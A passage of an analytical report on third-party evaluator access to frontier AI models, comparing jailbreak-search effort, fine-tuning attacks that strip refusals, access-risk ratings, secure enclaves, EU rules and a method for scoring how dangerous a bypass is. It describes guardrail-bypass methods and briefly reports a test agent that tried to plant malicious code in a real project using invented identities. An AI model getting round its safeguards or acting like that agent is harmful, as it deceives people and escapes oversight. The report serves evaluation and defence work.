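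That zero applies to one attack. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the system card by Penligent, a security vendor. OpenAI fixed the ones UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. For the next model, Astra, OpenAI worked more on the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the earlier family.

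### Hours of expert work

The companies' accounts describe the kinds of weakness the testers found, but not how much effort it took to find them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures that effort as the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a model without safeguards. By then, UK AISI had found such a jailbreak for every system it had tested.

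UK AISI compared how long it took to jailbreak two leading models, released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The older model took 10 minutes, because a publicly known vulnerability still worked on it. The newer one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the tester had to invent a new jailbreak. UK AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of guardrails and to companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster.

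Progress elsewhere was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and guardrails on requests outside biology were often much easier to bypass. More capable models weren't noticeably better at resisting attacks. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard test of ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. UK AISI thinks the difference depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into the guardrails.

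OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) later reported that UK AISI had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had provided, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then changed the guardrails several times, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

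These figures measure the effort of finding a jailbreak for the first time, not of reusing one. UK AISI also timed its own experts, and it expects a novice would take far longer.

### What ordinary access found

In some other tests, by comparison, the attackers had little more than a chat window. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's protections for models that might help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its evidence for these protections includes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an early version of the company's classifiers. They received feedback from an automatic grader on how good the model's answers were, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

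Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four took 50 hours on average and at least 33 hours each. A method that worked on some questions didn't make the rest easy. Even those who had answered seven spent at least three more hours on the last one.

HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* instead describes the 339 as all of the participants, who sent more than 300,000 messages between them. It reports that one of the four winners used a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline case, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. An earlier study with 405 invited testers and over 3,000 hours of attempts had produced no universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to most of the questions.

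Anthropic warns against applying these results directly to its released models. The classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the challenge, and it tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so they could be weaker. It tested the newer classifiers on about 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions, and they blocked 99.7%. That is a good score against known methods, but CAISI and UK AISI looked for methods outside the test set and found some.

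### The same models under eleven attacks

Che and colleagues made a much more controlled comparison than any of these. They ran the same 11 attacks on all 65 models from which they had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge. Five of the attacks changed only the input, and six changed the model's activations or weights.

The researchers used eight removal methods and reported the best model from each. These eight models averaged about 28% on the test of hazardous knowledge before any attack. The best input attack on each model raised the average to only 32%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 61%, most of the way back to the original model's 70%.

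The fine-tuning attacks also took little effort. None used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps, and a single step restored more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. In a smaller experiment on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks.

Che and colleagues also tested whether the results of tampering attacks help predict how badly a model will do against the worst input attack. Predictions based on four input attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with the true results, and replacing some of those attacks with tampering attacks raised the correlation to 0.83. This modest gain suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit related weaknesses, so an evaluator who alters a model learns something about what an ordinary user could do to it.

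The study compares changing the input with changing the model, which is not quite the same as comparing levels of access. Some of the input attacks used gradients or token probabilities, which a customer of a commercial model usually can't see. This probably makes the result stronger evidence about access. Removing those attacks couldn't raise the best input score, so the gap between an ordinary customer and someone who can fine-tune the model would be at least as wide.

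### Whether access made the difference

It is tempting to line up the figures for commercial models and read off the effect of access:

| Test | Topic | Access | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public challenge, reported by Anthropic | Chemical weapons | Chat, plus feedback from a grader | At least 33 hours, 50 on average |
| UK AISI, first model | Biology | Not stated | 10 minutes |
| UK AISI, model released six months later | Biology | Not stated | Over 7 hours |
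| UK AISI on GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | Not stated | 6 hours |

Even if UK AISI had deep access in the last two tests, the results don't show that access cuts the work from 50 hours to six or seven, because the tests used different models, guardrails, questions and definitions of success. UK AISI's testers were also professionals, while the challenge was open to the public. The biggest difference in the table, between 10 minutes and seven hours, comes from the guardrails.

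The same problem affects the two companies' accounts. CAISI and UK AISI had more access than other testers, but they also had more expertise, months of time, design documents, regular conversations with the developers, and a series of new versions to practise on. Any of these could explain much of what they found. Anthropic lists long collaboration as a separate reason for the testers' success, because it let them build up knowledge of the system.

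There is also direct evidence that skilled people can find jailbreaks without deep access. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by UK AISI researchers, reports an automated method that found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and defeated GPT-5's input classifier with only black-box access. This weakens any claim that finding such jailbreaks requires scores or gradients. Deep access may still save a great deal of time, though. UK AISI had also been testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's guardrails for many months by then, and what it learned from deeper access may have helped its researchers design the black-box method.

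None of the tests on commercial models varied only the level of access. Che and colleagues came closest by keeping the model and the team the same throughout, but they used only one small model, and the reservation about what they varied still applies. In the sandbagging game described earlier, the detecting team did slightly better once it had more access, but by then it had also had longer to study the models.

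A proper experiment wouldn't be hard to design. A developer could give testers of similar skill the same documents and the same amount of time, and choose at random which of them see classifier scores. It would then check every jailbreak on the public product, with all its guardrails running, and compare the two groups. The testers would have to be experts, because at the public challenge's success rate of about 1.2%, a group of 20 people without scores would have a 79% chance of finding no jailbreaks, and the comparison would show very little.

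Until somebody runs such an experiment, the case for deep access to commercial guardrails rests on the testers' experience, the reasons given in the previous section, and the results from small open models. Together, these make it likely that access helps, but they don't show how much, or whether classifier scores help more than a good design document.

### Testers with more access than any attacker

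Even if testers find more with deep access, some of what they find may not matter. A customer can't read the safety monitor's reasoning or ask OpenAI to switch off account bans, so a jailbreak that depends on either may be less dangerous than it seems. OpenAI says of its own results that UK AISI found some failures that malicious users would have much more trouble finding. In its safety policy, as quoted in its 2025 report, Anthropic asks for tests showing that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently.

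Some evidence suggests that tests of unguarded models overstate what people can do with a jailbreak. Anthropic gave 24 people with a scientific background but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. A third of them had only internet search, another third also had an unguarded ("helpful-only") model, and the rest had a guarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the group with only internet search.

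This evidence suggests that testing a helpful-only model would have greatly overestimated the danger of that jailbreak. But each group had only eight people, and the group with the jailbreak had technical trouble at the start, so Anthropic gave it an extra day. Anthropic cautions that other jailbreaks may reduce a model's abilities less. The one OpenAI tested on CyberGym barely reduced them, and UK AISI's jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's.

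Che and colleagues defend tests that go beyond what attackers can do. They compare such tests to structural engineering, where a building must withstand several times its expected load. The comparison works well when a guardrail passes, but when one fails, the test doesn't show whether anyone could cause the same failure in practice.

Passing a test with deep access doesn't guarantee that a guardrail will withstand ordinary attacks. UK AISI's input attack outperformed fine-tuning on five of Che and colleagues' 65 models. A tester with deep access and one week may be less likely to break a commercial product's guardrail than thousands of people with ordinary accounts and a year.

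The other argument for such tests is that attackers improve. In September 2025 OpenAI could reasonably say that UK AISI's inside view made jailbreaks much easier to find. Five months later, Davies and colleagues had automated the search for jailbreaks against some of the strongest classifiers in use, without any inside view. They beat only GPT-5's input classifier, not OpenAI's full set of guardrails, and account monitoring might well stop a customer who tried such a search. Still, a developer that had ignored weaknesses because only privileged testers could find them would have had little time to reconsider.

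So the objection is right when the question is how likely a customer is to get harmful help from the product today. To measure that, evaluators need to repeat the attack through an ordinary account, with every classifier running and the bans switched back on, and report how many flags they set off. A developer that wants to know which weaknesses to fix, or whether a guardrail will still hold in a year, should take the results of deeper tests at face value.

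Account bans mainly hinder people who are still developing a jailbreak. Finding one may take thousands of attempts and set off many alarms, but using a finished one may take only a few messages. If a jailbreak leaks from an evaluator, whoever receives it doesn't need the access that was used to find it, so it can still be dangerous even if no real attacker could have discovered it.

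## Deciding how much access to give, and in what form

An evaluator can't unlearn a jailbreak, so it is best to decide how much they will see before testing starts. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators ask only for the access their test needs, and that developers build test environments that make it hard to extract anything more. This is sensible advice, but both sides have to agree on the purpose of a test before they can tell what access it needs.

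It helps if the developer and the evaluator first write down the claim to be tested. They can then work out the least access that could show it to be false. Several arrangements will usually provide that access, and they should choose the one that leaves as little dangerous material as possible with the evaluator. For example, an evaluator could fine-tune a model by uploading training data to the developer's servers or by receiving a copy of the weights. The test might be the same, but the theft of an evaluator's laptop would be far more serious if the weights were on it.

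Charnock and colleagues base the level of access on the model instead of the claim. They suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and grey-box access for a significant jump in ability. They would reserve white-box access mainly for much larger jumps, or for cases where the decision to release depends on the results. The two approaches fit together fairly well, since the size of the jump can be used to decide how much evidence to ask for, and the claim to decide what kind.

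### Three claims worked through

Suppose a developer claims that its safety classifiers block at least 99% of requests for help with making pathogens more dangerous. The evaluator needs a helpful-only model with the classifiers running, so that the model's own refusals don't count as blocks, and an account that the developer won't ban. By the rule of three, about 300 varied attacks without a miss would support the claim. If the classifiers read only inputs, the evaluator needs only the verdict on each input. Classifier scores would make misses easier to find, but the evaluator can measure the miss rate without them.

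The helpful-only model may write a harmful answer every time the classifiers miss an attack, and the evaluator has little reason to keep those answers. The developer could store them on its own servers and give the evaluator an interface that reports only whether the classifiers blocked each attack. Someone independent would still have to read a sample of the answers on those servers, because a miss that produced a useless answer shouldn't count for much. This arrangement keeps the harmful answers off the evaluator's computers, but it can't hide the bypass, because the evaluator wrote the attacks and knows which ones worked.

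A different developer might claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network. Refuting this claim takes less access than confirming it. The evaluator can start with a helpful-only model with its classifiers off, and give it good tools and a generous budget. If the model breaks in, the claim is false and the evaluator doesn't need to look at the internals. If it fails, the evaluator may have used it badly or the model may be sandbagging, so the next step is to fine-tune it on a few correct examples, as the detecting team did in the sandbagging game.

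For hacking tests, the main decision about the form of access is what the model can reach. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, describes hacking tests that UK AISI ran with internet access and without the developer's cybersecurity guardrails. The researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Nobody had leaked anything or abused their access. A simulated network with no outside connection would have prevented the incident but made the test less realistic.

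The claim that a guardrail survives fine-tuning should specify the kind of fine-tuning. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, the claim may mean only that customers can't use the service to train away the model's refusals. The evaluator then needs the same service, with the same checks on training data that customers face. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the guardrail has to withstand any training method, so the evaluator must be free to choose the training data and settings. Even then, the evaluator doesn't need a copy of the weights, because the developer can run the training on its own servers, let the evaluator test the fine-tuned model, and delete that model afterwards.

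Deleting the fine-tuned model matters because a model that has lost its refusals is in effect a helpful-only model. The evaluator still has the training data that removed the refusals, which could be a very small file, judging by Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks. But the file is useful only to someone who can fine-tune the model, whereas anyone with an account can try a jailbreak.

Evaluators who start from a claim may test only what it covers. UK AISI found configuration errors in OpenAI's moderation by testing the whole product, and testing a claim about one classifier wouldn't have revealed them. It would be wise to reserve part of the testing time for an open-ended search. The developer also shouldn't be the only one choosing the claims, since it could keep access shallow by making narrow ones.

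### Why querying rates higher than reading the internals

Developers also need to know what could go wrong with the access they have chosen. Hurel and colleagues drew up an Access–Risk Matrix for this purpose. It sets eight kinds of access against their seven security risks and "weaponisation", which means using the model to cause real-world harm. They rate most combinations as high, medium or low and leave out those that don't apply. These are their ratings for jailbreaks and other safety bypasses:

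| Kind of access | Bypass risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and seeing outputs | High | Patterns in the refusals can be exploited |
| Modifying internals | High | Fine-tuning can remove safety training |
| Reading internals | Medium | Inspection helps to target a bypass |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | Medium | Knowing the instructions helps to target them |
| Evaluation data and results | Medium | They reveal known vulnerabilities and defences |
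| Tools and connected systems | Medium | Outside content can carry prompt injections |
| Training data | Low | It may reveal ways round privacy protections |
| Computing infrastructure | Low | Flaws in it may bypass controls in the application |

The researchers rate a kind of access as high when it is a primary mechanism for the threat and the attack would be significantly harder without it, and as medium when it helps but isn't the primary mechanism. Sending messages to a model therefore rates higher than reading its activations. A jailbreak is an input, so nobody can try one without sending inputs. Reading activations may help an attacker work out which inputs to try, but the attacker still has to send them. Modifying the model is also rated high because it can remove a guardrail directly.

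Bypass risk doesn't simply rise with the depth of access, though some other risks come closer to doing so. The risk of model theft, for example, is rated medium for querying and high for reading internals. Modifying internals has four high ratings, and Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest kind of access overall. They consider querying among the least risky, even though it is rated high for bypasses.

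The ratings don't show how much danger one more evaluator adds. An ordinary account on the public product adds almost none, because every customer can already query it, but an account on an unreleased helpful-only model adds a great deal. Both would be rated "high" because the matrix has no separate row for access with the guardrails off.

The medium rating for evaluation results also looks too low in some cases. A summary of the languages in which a classifier is weak only helps an attacker search for a jailbreak, whereas a results file containing a working jailbreak makes the search unnecessary. The file arguably meets the researchers' own definition of high. They do rate evaluation results as high for accidental exposure.

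The 39 experts consulted had few public incidents to go on, and Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to reclassification. Google, which develops models itself, supported the project, although the paper doesn't necessarily represent Google's views. The matrix covers only closed models and leaves out access by regulators and law enforcement. Developers can use it as a checklist of concerns, but adding up the ratings or treating them as measurements would be a mistake.

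### Interfaces, on-site work and enclaves

Most outside evaluators work through an interface. The developer runs the model, and the evaluator sends requests and receives only the kinds of information the two have agreed on. Charnock and colleagues note that an interface can offer some grey-box and white-box tools without giving direct access to the weights. But everything it returns ends up on the evaluator's computers, and some of it may reveal more than the developer intended. Log-probabilities, for example, can be enough to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

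Evaluators can also work in the developer's offices, on its machines. Charnock and colleagues point to other industries that use document rooms, escorts and staff screening. If evaluators can't bring their own devices or copy files, transcripts and scores stay on site along with the weights. Working this way also takes more staff time on both sides, and evaluators may not be able to use all their usual tools.

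A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, so even the machine's operator can't read it. It can also prove which program it is running. An evaluator's program could therefore examine a model's internals inside the enclave without the evaluator holding the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a system of this kind. A standard interface would supply signals from inside the model, and everything leaving the enclave would pass through a controlled exit that limits how much anyone could extract.

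According to the proposal, the underlying hardware technology is ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the part designed for evaluations. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools generally probably need to handle large computations more efficiently. So for now, most developers are choosing between an interface and on-site work.

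Enclaves are much better at protecting weights than at containing a bypass, mainly because weights are so much larger. If a model's weights fill a terabyte and the enclave lets out one megabyte of data a day, leaking the weights would take a million days, or more than 2,700 years. A 500-word jailbreak takes up about three kilobytes, so more than 300 of them could leave each day under the same limit. The developer could lower the limit, but an evaluator who typed in the jailbreak would still know it and could share it outside the enclave.

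| | Restricted interface | On-site work | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Stay with the developer, though outputs may reveal some details | Stay on site if evaluators can't copy files | Stay inside |
| **Harmful answers and transcripts** | Leave unless the interface withholds them | Stay on site if evaluators can't copy files | Stay inside unless the exit lets them through |
| **A bypass short enough to remember** | Leaves with the evaluator | Leaves with the evaluator | Leaves with the evaluator |
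| **The evaluator's tests** | The developer can usually see them | The developer can usually see them | Can stay hidden from the developer |

Consistent with this, Hurel and colleagues' security controls list enclaves as a protection against model theft and accidental exposure, but not against jailbreaks.

An enclave could still keep a bypass from leaking if an automated search found it. The evaluator could run the search inside the enclave and receive only the number of jailbreaks found, while the successful inputs went straight to the developer. The evaluator would then have no jailbreaks to leak, but would be unable to check whether they were really different from one another or build on them in the next round. This arrangement would suit a final check on a guardrail better than the long, adaptive work that UK AISI did with Anthropic and OpenAI.

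### Keeping the tests from the developer

Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, it can train the next model on them, and a good score will no longer mean much. This can happen by accident if logs of the test end up in a training set. An evaluator who spent a year building a difficult test would then have to build a new one.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission. This is reasonable, but it conflicts with another reasonable request, from Hurel and colleagues, that developers log and review evaluators' sessions, partly to catch attempts to steal or copy the model.

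Developers and evaluators could compromise by logging who connected, when, and how much data they received, but not what they asked. These logs would probably reveal someone trying to copy the model through millions of queries. They wouldn't reveal an evaluator who used a helpful-only model to plan a crime, which may take only a few messages. Developers therefore have a stronger case for reading the messages when the access is riskier.

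Some tests only work if the developer reads the content. Account monitoring, for example, is a guardrail, and the evaluator can't find out whether it would catch a jailbreaker unless it analyses the conversations. The evaluator could allow this for that part of the test, use separate questions for it, and keep the rest private. If an attack works, the evaluator will have to show it to the developer anyway, because the developer can't fix the weakness without seeing it.

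An enclave could in principle protect both the developer and the evaluator. The developer would supply the weights, the evaluator would supply the questions, and only the agreed results would come out. The same secrecy would make misuse inside the enclave hard to notice, so they would need to agree in advance on which programs it may run.

### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed terms. Its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. The people who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

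Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they search early for qualified evaluators and still can't appoint any. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access to the model. "As appropriate", this includes activations, gradients, raw output scores and chains of thought. It also includes the version with the fewest guardrails, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The text gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum.

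How much access to give depends a lot on the meaning of "appropriate". The glossary in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code as first published, defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. A developer could, with some justification, cite "necessary" to refuse gradients to an evaluator who only wants to count a classifier's misses. The definition also covers best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, black-box access can be enough for some models. They also note that neither the Code nor AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, describes concretely when each kind of access is necessary.

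AEF-1, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, sets "minimum operating conditions", one of which is enough technical access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This ties access to the purpose of the test, as starting from a claim does. AEF-1 leaves the evaluator and the developer to agree on how much access is enough.

Under the Code, the more a developer relies on a guardrail to justify releasing a model, the more thoroughly it has to test that guardrail, including under attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. A developer who argues that its model could help with a bioweapon but that its classifiers will stop this should therefore accept deep testing of the classifiers. If the developer argues instead that the model lacks the ability, it should expect most of the scrutiny to focus on that claim.

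In return, evaluators need proper security procedures and must agree to protect confidential information. The access terms also allow background checks on people who might get access to unreleased weights. Signatories must consider the security risks of deeper access and protect against them, so the Code doesn't oblige them to share a helpful-only model insecurely.

### The Claude model withheld from UK testers

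In practice, access varies far more than these rules suggest, from over a month for the private testers of GPT-5.6 to less than a week for some evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026, UK AISI, one of the most experienced evaluators, got no access to a new Anthropic model before its release.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to submit the model to UK AISI, although similar US organisations had access. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

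Mythos 5.1 and the generally available Claude Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do work that Fable blocks. UK AISI could presumably attack Fable's guardrails like any customer, but without Mythos it would have had much more trouble telling what those guardrails were blocking.

The reason for the refusal is still unclear. In June, the US government had restricted exports of the previous models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over national security risks. Two weeks later it let more than 100 trusted US organisations use Mythos 5, as Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported. Ticong points out that UK AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 despite similar restrictions, so export restrictions may not explain the refusal. In a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models,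 minister says*, UK AISI says only that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1.

The problem soon affected OpenAI too. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told *Politico* that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, but that claim seems inconsistent with UK AISI's early access to Astra.

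In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal by Washington. Narayan didn't name every model, so it isn't clear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He admitted that Britain couldn't count on keeping this access while it relied on other countries' technology. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models.

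None of this seems to have depended on what UK AISI wanted to test or how well it could protect a model. A careful procedure for choosing access helps only if a developer, and in this case also its government, is willing to give some.

### How generous to be

Charnock and colleagues argue for wider access mainly because it makes evaluations more accurate. Evaluators with deeper access and more time miss fewer dangerous abilities. They are also less likely to exaggerate those abilities, since they can repeat tests and see more of the context. Outsiders have more reason to trust the results if evaluators can check the developer's methods and repeat its tests, because the developer then can't as easily publish only its best runs.

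They also take developers' worries seriously. Besides the risk that a bypass is leaked or misused, they mention that an evaluator who works for several companies may accidentally carry trade secrets between them. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and long tests can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a staff member who looks after the evaluators. Tlaie and Farrell suggest a shared platform for access rules, evaluation methods and data-sharing safeguards, which would also reduce negotiation.

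The comparison with other industries is convincing for documents and weights but weaker for bypasses. A bank's auditor can do some damage with a few remembered figures, but a remembered jailbreak can work for anyone the evaluator tells, at least until the developer fixes the weakness. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits of access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already submit to outside assessments voluntarily. This shows that companies find some access worthwhile, but they may have volunteered because they could keep it shallow.

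Classifier scores and design documents help evaluators find bypasses sooner, and they reveal little that lets someone cause harm directly, as long as the documents don't include working attacks. A helpful-only model or a fine-tuned copy without refusals will help anyone who can log in to it, even with harmful requests. It therefore makes sense for developers to share scores and documents fairly freely with evaluators who have decent security, and to keep the strictest conditions for access with the guardrails off. A developer who followed the usual scale from black-box to white-box would do nearly the opposite, because that scale puts helpful-only models at the shallowest level and classifier scores a step deeper.

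## Judging how dangerous a bypass finding is

A successful test leaves the evaluator with at least one working bypass, however carefully the developer limits access. The team then has to decide which findings are urgent. Ranking them by how much access the evaluator had would be a mistake, because that mainly reflects how hard a bypass was to find, and someone who receives a leaked bypass doesn't have to find it.

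### Access to find and access to use

Suppose an evaluator watches classifier scores for two weeks and finds a paragraph of text that gets past the classifier. The evaluator needed grey-box access to find it, but anyone with an ordinary account may be able to use it. Training data that removes a model's refusals, by contrast, is nearly useless to a customer who can't fine-tune the model.

The access needed to use a bypass limits how many people could exploit it after a leak. Outsiders may also discover the bypass themselves, and how soon they do depends partly on the access needed to find it. If an evaluator found a jailbreak through an ordinary account, other customers can find it too, and some may already have. A jailbreak found with classifier scores will probably stay unknown for longer, but perhaps not much longer, since UK AISI researchers have automated the search for universal jailbreaks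 using only black-box access.

The evaluator can find out what access a bypass requires by trying it on the public product through an ordinary account. A bypass often works on only some attempts. An attack that scored just under the blocking threshold in a test version may fail if the public product's threshold is slightly lower, and small changes in wording can change whether it is blocked. So the evaluator should repeat the attempt and record the success rate. If the bypass works 16 times out of 20, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%.

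### How much a bypass opens

A jailbreak that unlocks one request is usually much less useful to an attacker than a universal one, but "universal" needs a threshold. The safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. A jailbreak that passes this threshold may still not get an attacker every answer a project needs. For five requests picked at random, a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests will cover all five only about 24% of the time, compared with 77% for one that works on 95%. Similarly, in Anthropic's public challenge, very few of the people who got past the first question answered all eight.

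Even a universal jailbreak does little harm if the answers are already in a textbook. The team therefore has to compare the jailbroken model with what people can get from other models, search engines and ordinary tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that widely available tools can complete 100 of 200 hacking tasks, and a helpful-only version of the new model can complete the same 100 and 50 more. Those 50 tasks represent the serious ability that the guardrails block. If the jailbroken model completes the 100 easy tasks and 10 of the 50 others, the jailbreak gives access to a fifth of that ability. Comparing raw scores, 110 tasks against the helpful-only model's 150, would make the jailbreak look far more dangerous.

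The danger of a bypass depends partly on whether attackers could get the same help from another model whose guardrails are cheap to bypass. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, on each of four leading models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, which suggests that finding one on either model would cost more than $14,200. An attacker who wants help that Grok 4.5 can also provide has little reason to pay for a jailbreak of Fable 5. However, the search was basic, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

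A bypass is also more dangerous if it takes little skill to use. An attacker may need skill at handling the model, skill in the subject, or both. Anyone can paste in one message, but if the model responds with ten possible software flaws and nine are imaginary, only someone who already knows a lot about hacking can pick out the real one.

### How long it lasts and how far it spreads

Account monitoring matters most for bypasses that take many attempts. If a jailbreak works on 5% of tries and the developer bans an account after ten, a user has about a 40% chance of succeeding before the ban. With 200 tries, the user would almost certainly succeed. An attacker who opens five accounts has about a 92% chance, so bans help much less if new accounts are easy to get. A jailbreak that works on the first try and looks like ordinary office work may never trigger a flag.

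Some bypasses take much longer to fix than others. OpenAI fixed the two security flaws CAISI found within one business day, while Anthropic had to restructure its guardrails to deal with one of the universal jailbreaks that government testers found. Some bypasses have no clean fix, because the harmful request looks almost the same as a harmless one that many customers make. The longer a fix takes, the more likely the bypass is to leak first. If a bypass has a 1% chance of leaking each week, the total chance is about 10% over ten weeks and 41% over a year.

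One developer's fix also doesn't protect other developers' models, and bypasses sometimes transfer between them. A guest on *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast episode, described jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that then worked on leading commercial ones. Nobody can monitor or ban someone who searches for jailbreaks on a downloaded model.

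The AI bug bounty programme 0DIN gives transfer a lot of weight. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* assigns 25% of the score to the share of vendors affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to how many subjects the jailbreak works on and 30% to the quality of the output. In its worked example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and gives answers of 80% quality scores 6.95 out of 10. But the formula doesn't compare the output with what people can already get elsewhere, so a jailbreak that made every model repeat the same well-known facts could score close to 10.

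### Scoring three invented findings

A team could rank its findings by multiplying the chance that a bypass leaks before the fix, the chance that it works on the public product, and the share of the serious ability that it opens. All the numbers here are invented:

| Finding | Leaks before the fix | Works on the public product | Share of serious ability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found on the public product | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
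| Found with classifier scores, usable without them | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.072 |
| Needs altered weights | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

The jailbreak found with classifier scores is rated 3.6 times as dangerous as the one found on the public product and 72 times as dangerous as the bypass that needs altered weights. Ranking the findings by depth of access would have put the altered-weights bypass first, although it is the least dangerous of the three. A team would also have overlooked the most dangerous finding if it had dismissed anything an ordinary customer couldn't have found.

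The chance of a leak is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate, but it doesn't affect the order here because it is the same for all three findings. It matters when some fixes take longer than others. With a 1% chance of a leak each week, if the jailbreak found on the public product took a year to fix, its score would rise to about 0.08 and it would move to the top.

The score also leaves out the chance that other people find the same bypass without a leak. Suppose outsiders have a 30% chance of finding the public-product jailbreak before the fix. The total chance that it gets out is then 37%, and its score is 0.074, slightly higher than that of the jailbreak found with classifier scores if nobody else is likely to find that one. The low score for the finding that depends on altered weights could also change. If the developer later published the weights, the 0.01 would become 1.0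 and the score would rise to 0.1, the highest of all.

The product also leaves out how much harm the ability could do. A score of 0.02 for help with a pathogen may deserve attention before a score of 0.072 for help with stealing passwords. Skill, monitoring and transfer to other models are missing too. A team could add a number for each, but every extra guess adds error. With three numbers, each off by a factor of two, the product can already be off by a factor of eight. Errors of that size probably wouldn't change the order of the two findings separated by a 72-fold gap in the example, but they might for the 3.6-fold gap. It would be sensible to use the product for a first sorting and then debate the cases near the top.

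### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026, a disagreement over how serious one bypass was led to two of the most capable AI models being taken off the market for over two weeks. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger guardrails, as with the later 5.1 versions. Only trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use Mythos.

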